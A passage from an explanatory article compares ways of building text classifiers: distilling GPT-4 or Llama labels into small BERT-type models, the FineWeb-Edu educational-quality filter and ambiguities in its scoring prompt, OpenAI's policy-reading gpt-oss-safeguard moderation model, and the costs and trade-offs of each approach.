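3. The researchers fine-tune a small classifier, such as BERT, on those 1,000 labels.
4. They test the classifier on 1,000 other texts with human labels.

The small classifier, often called the student, can then label the rest of the collection without GPT-4. These are the median scores for BERT over the 14 tasks, with GPT-4's own for comparison:

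| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 itself | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Pangakis and Wolken conclude that classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels perform comparably to those trained on human labels. This is a fair description of the results for BERT, but median F1 fell more for two related models, from 0.64 to 0.54 for DistilBERT and from 0.55 to 0.42 for RoBERTa.

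Although BERT's F1 scores were similar, the version trained on GPT-4's labels found more of the true cases but also included many more false ones, as GPT-4 did. Most of GPT-4's mistakes during prompt revision were also false positives. In one task, it labelled political speeches as being about immigration whenever they mentioned a foreign country or a foreign national, until Pangakis and Wolken added a sentence to the prompt ruling this out.

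If nobody had noticed the mistake, the classifier would probably have learned it. A classifier can average out random errors, because most of its training examples still have the right label. But if every speech that mentions Mexico is labelled "immigration", training on more of these labels only reinforces the wrong rule. Pangakis and Wolken warn that the classifier may magnify such errors.

Using more model-made labels can partly make up for their lower quality. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels had F1 scores about 3 points higher than those trained on the same number of model-made labels. Using 11,451 model-made labels reduced the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, and all the model's labelling cost less than $0.70. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for hate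 speech on TikTok, where 3,800 labels from a GPT model were at least as good for training as the same number of human ones. With 24,774 model-made labels, three of four classifiers did better than with the human labels, at a tenth of the cost. The choice of labelling model also matters, since a Qwen model's labels were slightly worse than human ones at equal numbers.

### The FineWeb-Edu filter

The same procedure works on a much larger scale for choosing web pages to train language models on. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of pages selected for their educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reproduces the prompt that the collection's makers used to have Llama 3, a language model from Meta, give a page up to five points for how useful it would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A page gets the first point for containing some basic information on educational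 topics, the third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and the fifth for being outstanding.

A small BERT-type classifier then learned to predict the scores, because scoring every page with a language model would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with one of Google's cheaper models would cost about $46 million. The last step is to set a cut-off score. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) closely follows this procedure for German. Llama-3.3-70B scored 500,000 pages, a smaller model learned from the scores, and the researchers set the cut-off for educational quality at 3.

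The scale needs some interpretation. Its points are added together, but the second is for pages that touch on education and do "not align closely with educational standards". Read literally, an excellent page cannot earn that point, so it cannot score more than four. Llama 3 may have treated the five descriptions as increasing levels of quality, which is sensible, but the prompt does not include that instruction. The small classifier learned from the resulting scores, and its input did not include the scale's wording.

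The ordinary meaning of "educational" is also broader than the category in the prompt. A clear explanation of a graduate-level theorem is educational in the ordinary sense, but it cannot earn the fourth point, which is for material no harder than grade school. The prompt is in the paper's appendix, but people can download the pages or run the classifier without reading the prompt.

People who do read the scale may apply it differently. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that human annotators following the FineWeb-Edu prompt gave scores averaging 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. With a cut-off of 3, a difference of that size could remove many pages. The study had selected pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewording, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. It also found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the classifier's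 scores in all 26 subject areas examined. Some increase is legitimate, because the fourth point on the scale requires clear writing, but it means a page's style can affect whether it counts as educational.

Later projects have reused the scale and the classifier. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses the original prompt for other languages and adds only the name of the language or similar information. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) uses the finished classifier, which accepts at most 512 tokens (a little under 400 words), so the researchers score longer texts in pieces and average the results, but the prompt is about the value of a page as a whole. Correcting the second point would not change any of these scores until a language model had scored new pages and researchers had trained a new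 classifier.

### Models that read the policy each time

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for deciding whether content breaks a platform's rules. Each time it runs, it takes a written policy and a text, and returns a decision with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier learns from labelled examples, as GLOCON's did, so changing the policy means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating, and later exempt single-player games by adding a sentence.

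This approach still uses human labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it based gpt-oss-safeguard on, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts when applying a policy. The aim was to teach the model to apply policies in general, including new ones, rather than to recognise a single fixed category.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives these results:

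| | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation data (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The accuracy figures are low because a text counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy in the prompt. OpenAI does not state how many policies there were. If there were ten and errors were independent, 92.6% accuracy on each would give an overall score of 46%.

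The table includes no traditional classifiers, but OpenAI writes that those trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still do better. It suggests training one when a complex risk justifies the effort. It recommends the policy-reading model when rules must change quickly, labelled examples are scarce, a subject is too nuanced for small classifiers, or a good explanation matters more than speed. A complex risk is hard to tell apart from a nuanced subject, so in practice the choice probably depends on how many good labels a platform has.

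These tests also do not measure whether the labels change correctly when the policy does, so they are weak evidence that a model follows the definitions it is given. This is a concern with newer models too. Jev reads its options and their definitions with every request, but Šuppa and Kopčan cite research in which it sometimes followed an option's name rather than its definition.

### Cost, changes to the rule and written reasons

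| | Trained on human labels | Trained on model-made labels | Reads the policy each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| To change the rule | People relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier | Researchers edit the prompt, have the model relabel the examples and retrain the classifier | Someone edits the policy |
| Written reason for a label | None from the classifier, although the codebook may suggest one | At most, the language model's reasons for the training labels | The model's reasoning about each text |

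OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include statements that do not reflect the policy in the prompt. A platform can use this reasoning to find the clause that probably mattered, but should check the clause against the text. Under any of these arrangements, testing a new rule requires fresh human labels.

Small classifiers are much cheaper to run. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that labelling a million news articles by topic would cost $6 to $10 with a fine-tuned model and $276 to $1,272 with a prompted one. These figures leave out the cost of the training labels. Pangakis and Wolken estimate that paying a trained research assistant to label 1,000 tweets would cost about $187. At that rate, the 120,000 labels used to train the news classifier would cost about $22,000, and a project would have to classify about 84 million articles before the fine-tuned model saved money compared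 with the cheapest prompted one. With only 1,000 labels, it would break even at about 700,000 articles, though the classifier would probably be less accurate.

Using a language model to label the training data lowers the break-even point further. Pangakis and Wolken calculated that, at 2024 prices, labelling 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4 would cost nearly $9,000, while using it to label 1,000 of them and training a small classifier on those labels would cost under $15.

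A trained classifier is also easier to keep unchanged, because a project can save its weights. The provider of a commercial model can change it at any time, and even without a change, the model may answer the same request differently. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev the same 6,324 requests twice, 173 labels changed.

Projects can combine these methods. On three of the six test sets where Jev's accuracy was below the published figure, Šuppa and Kopčan could usually reach that figure by accepting only Jev's more confident labels, which covered 41% to 87% of the texts. People or a trained classifier could label the rest.

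OpenAI combines them in the opposite order. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then applies the detailed policy to it. This saves computing power, although safety reasoning has still taken up to 16% of the total in some recent launches. But if the first classifier misses 5% of the harmful texts, Safety Reasoner never receives them. Similarly, if OpenAI extended a policy to a new kind of harm, the small classifier might not pass on any examples until someone retrained it.
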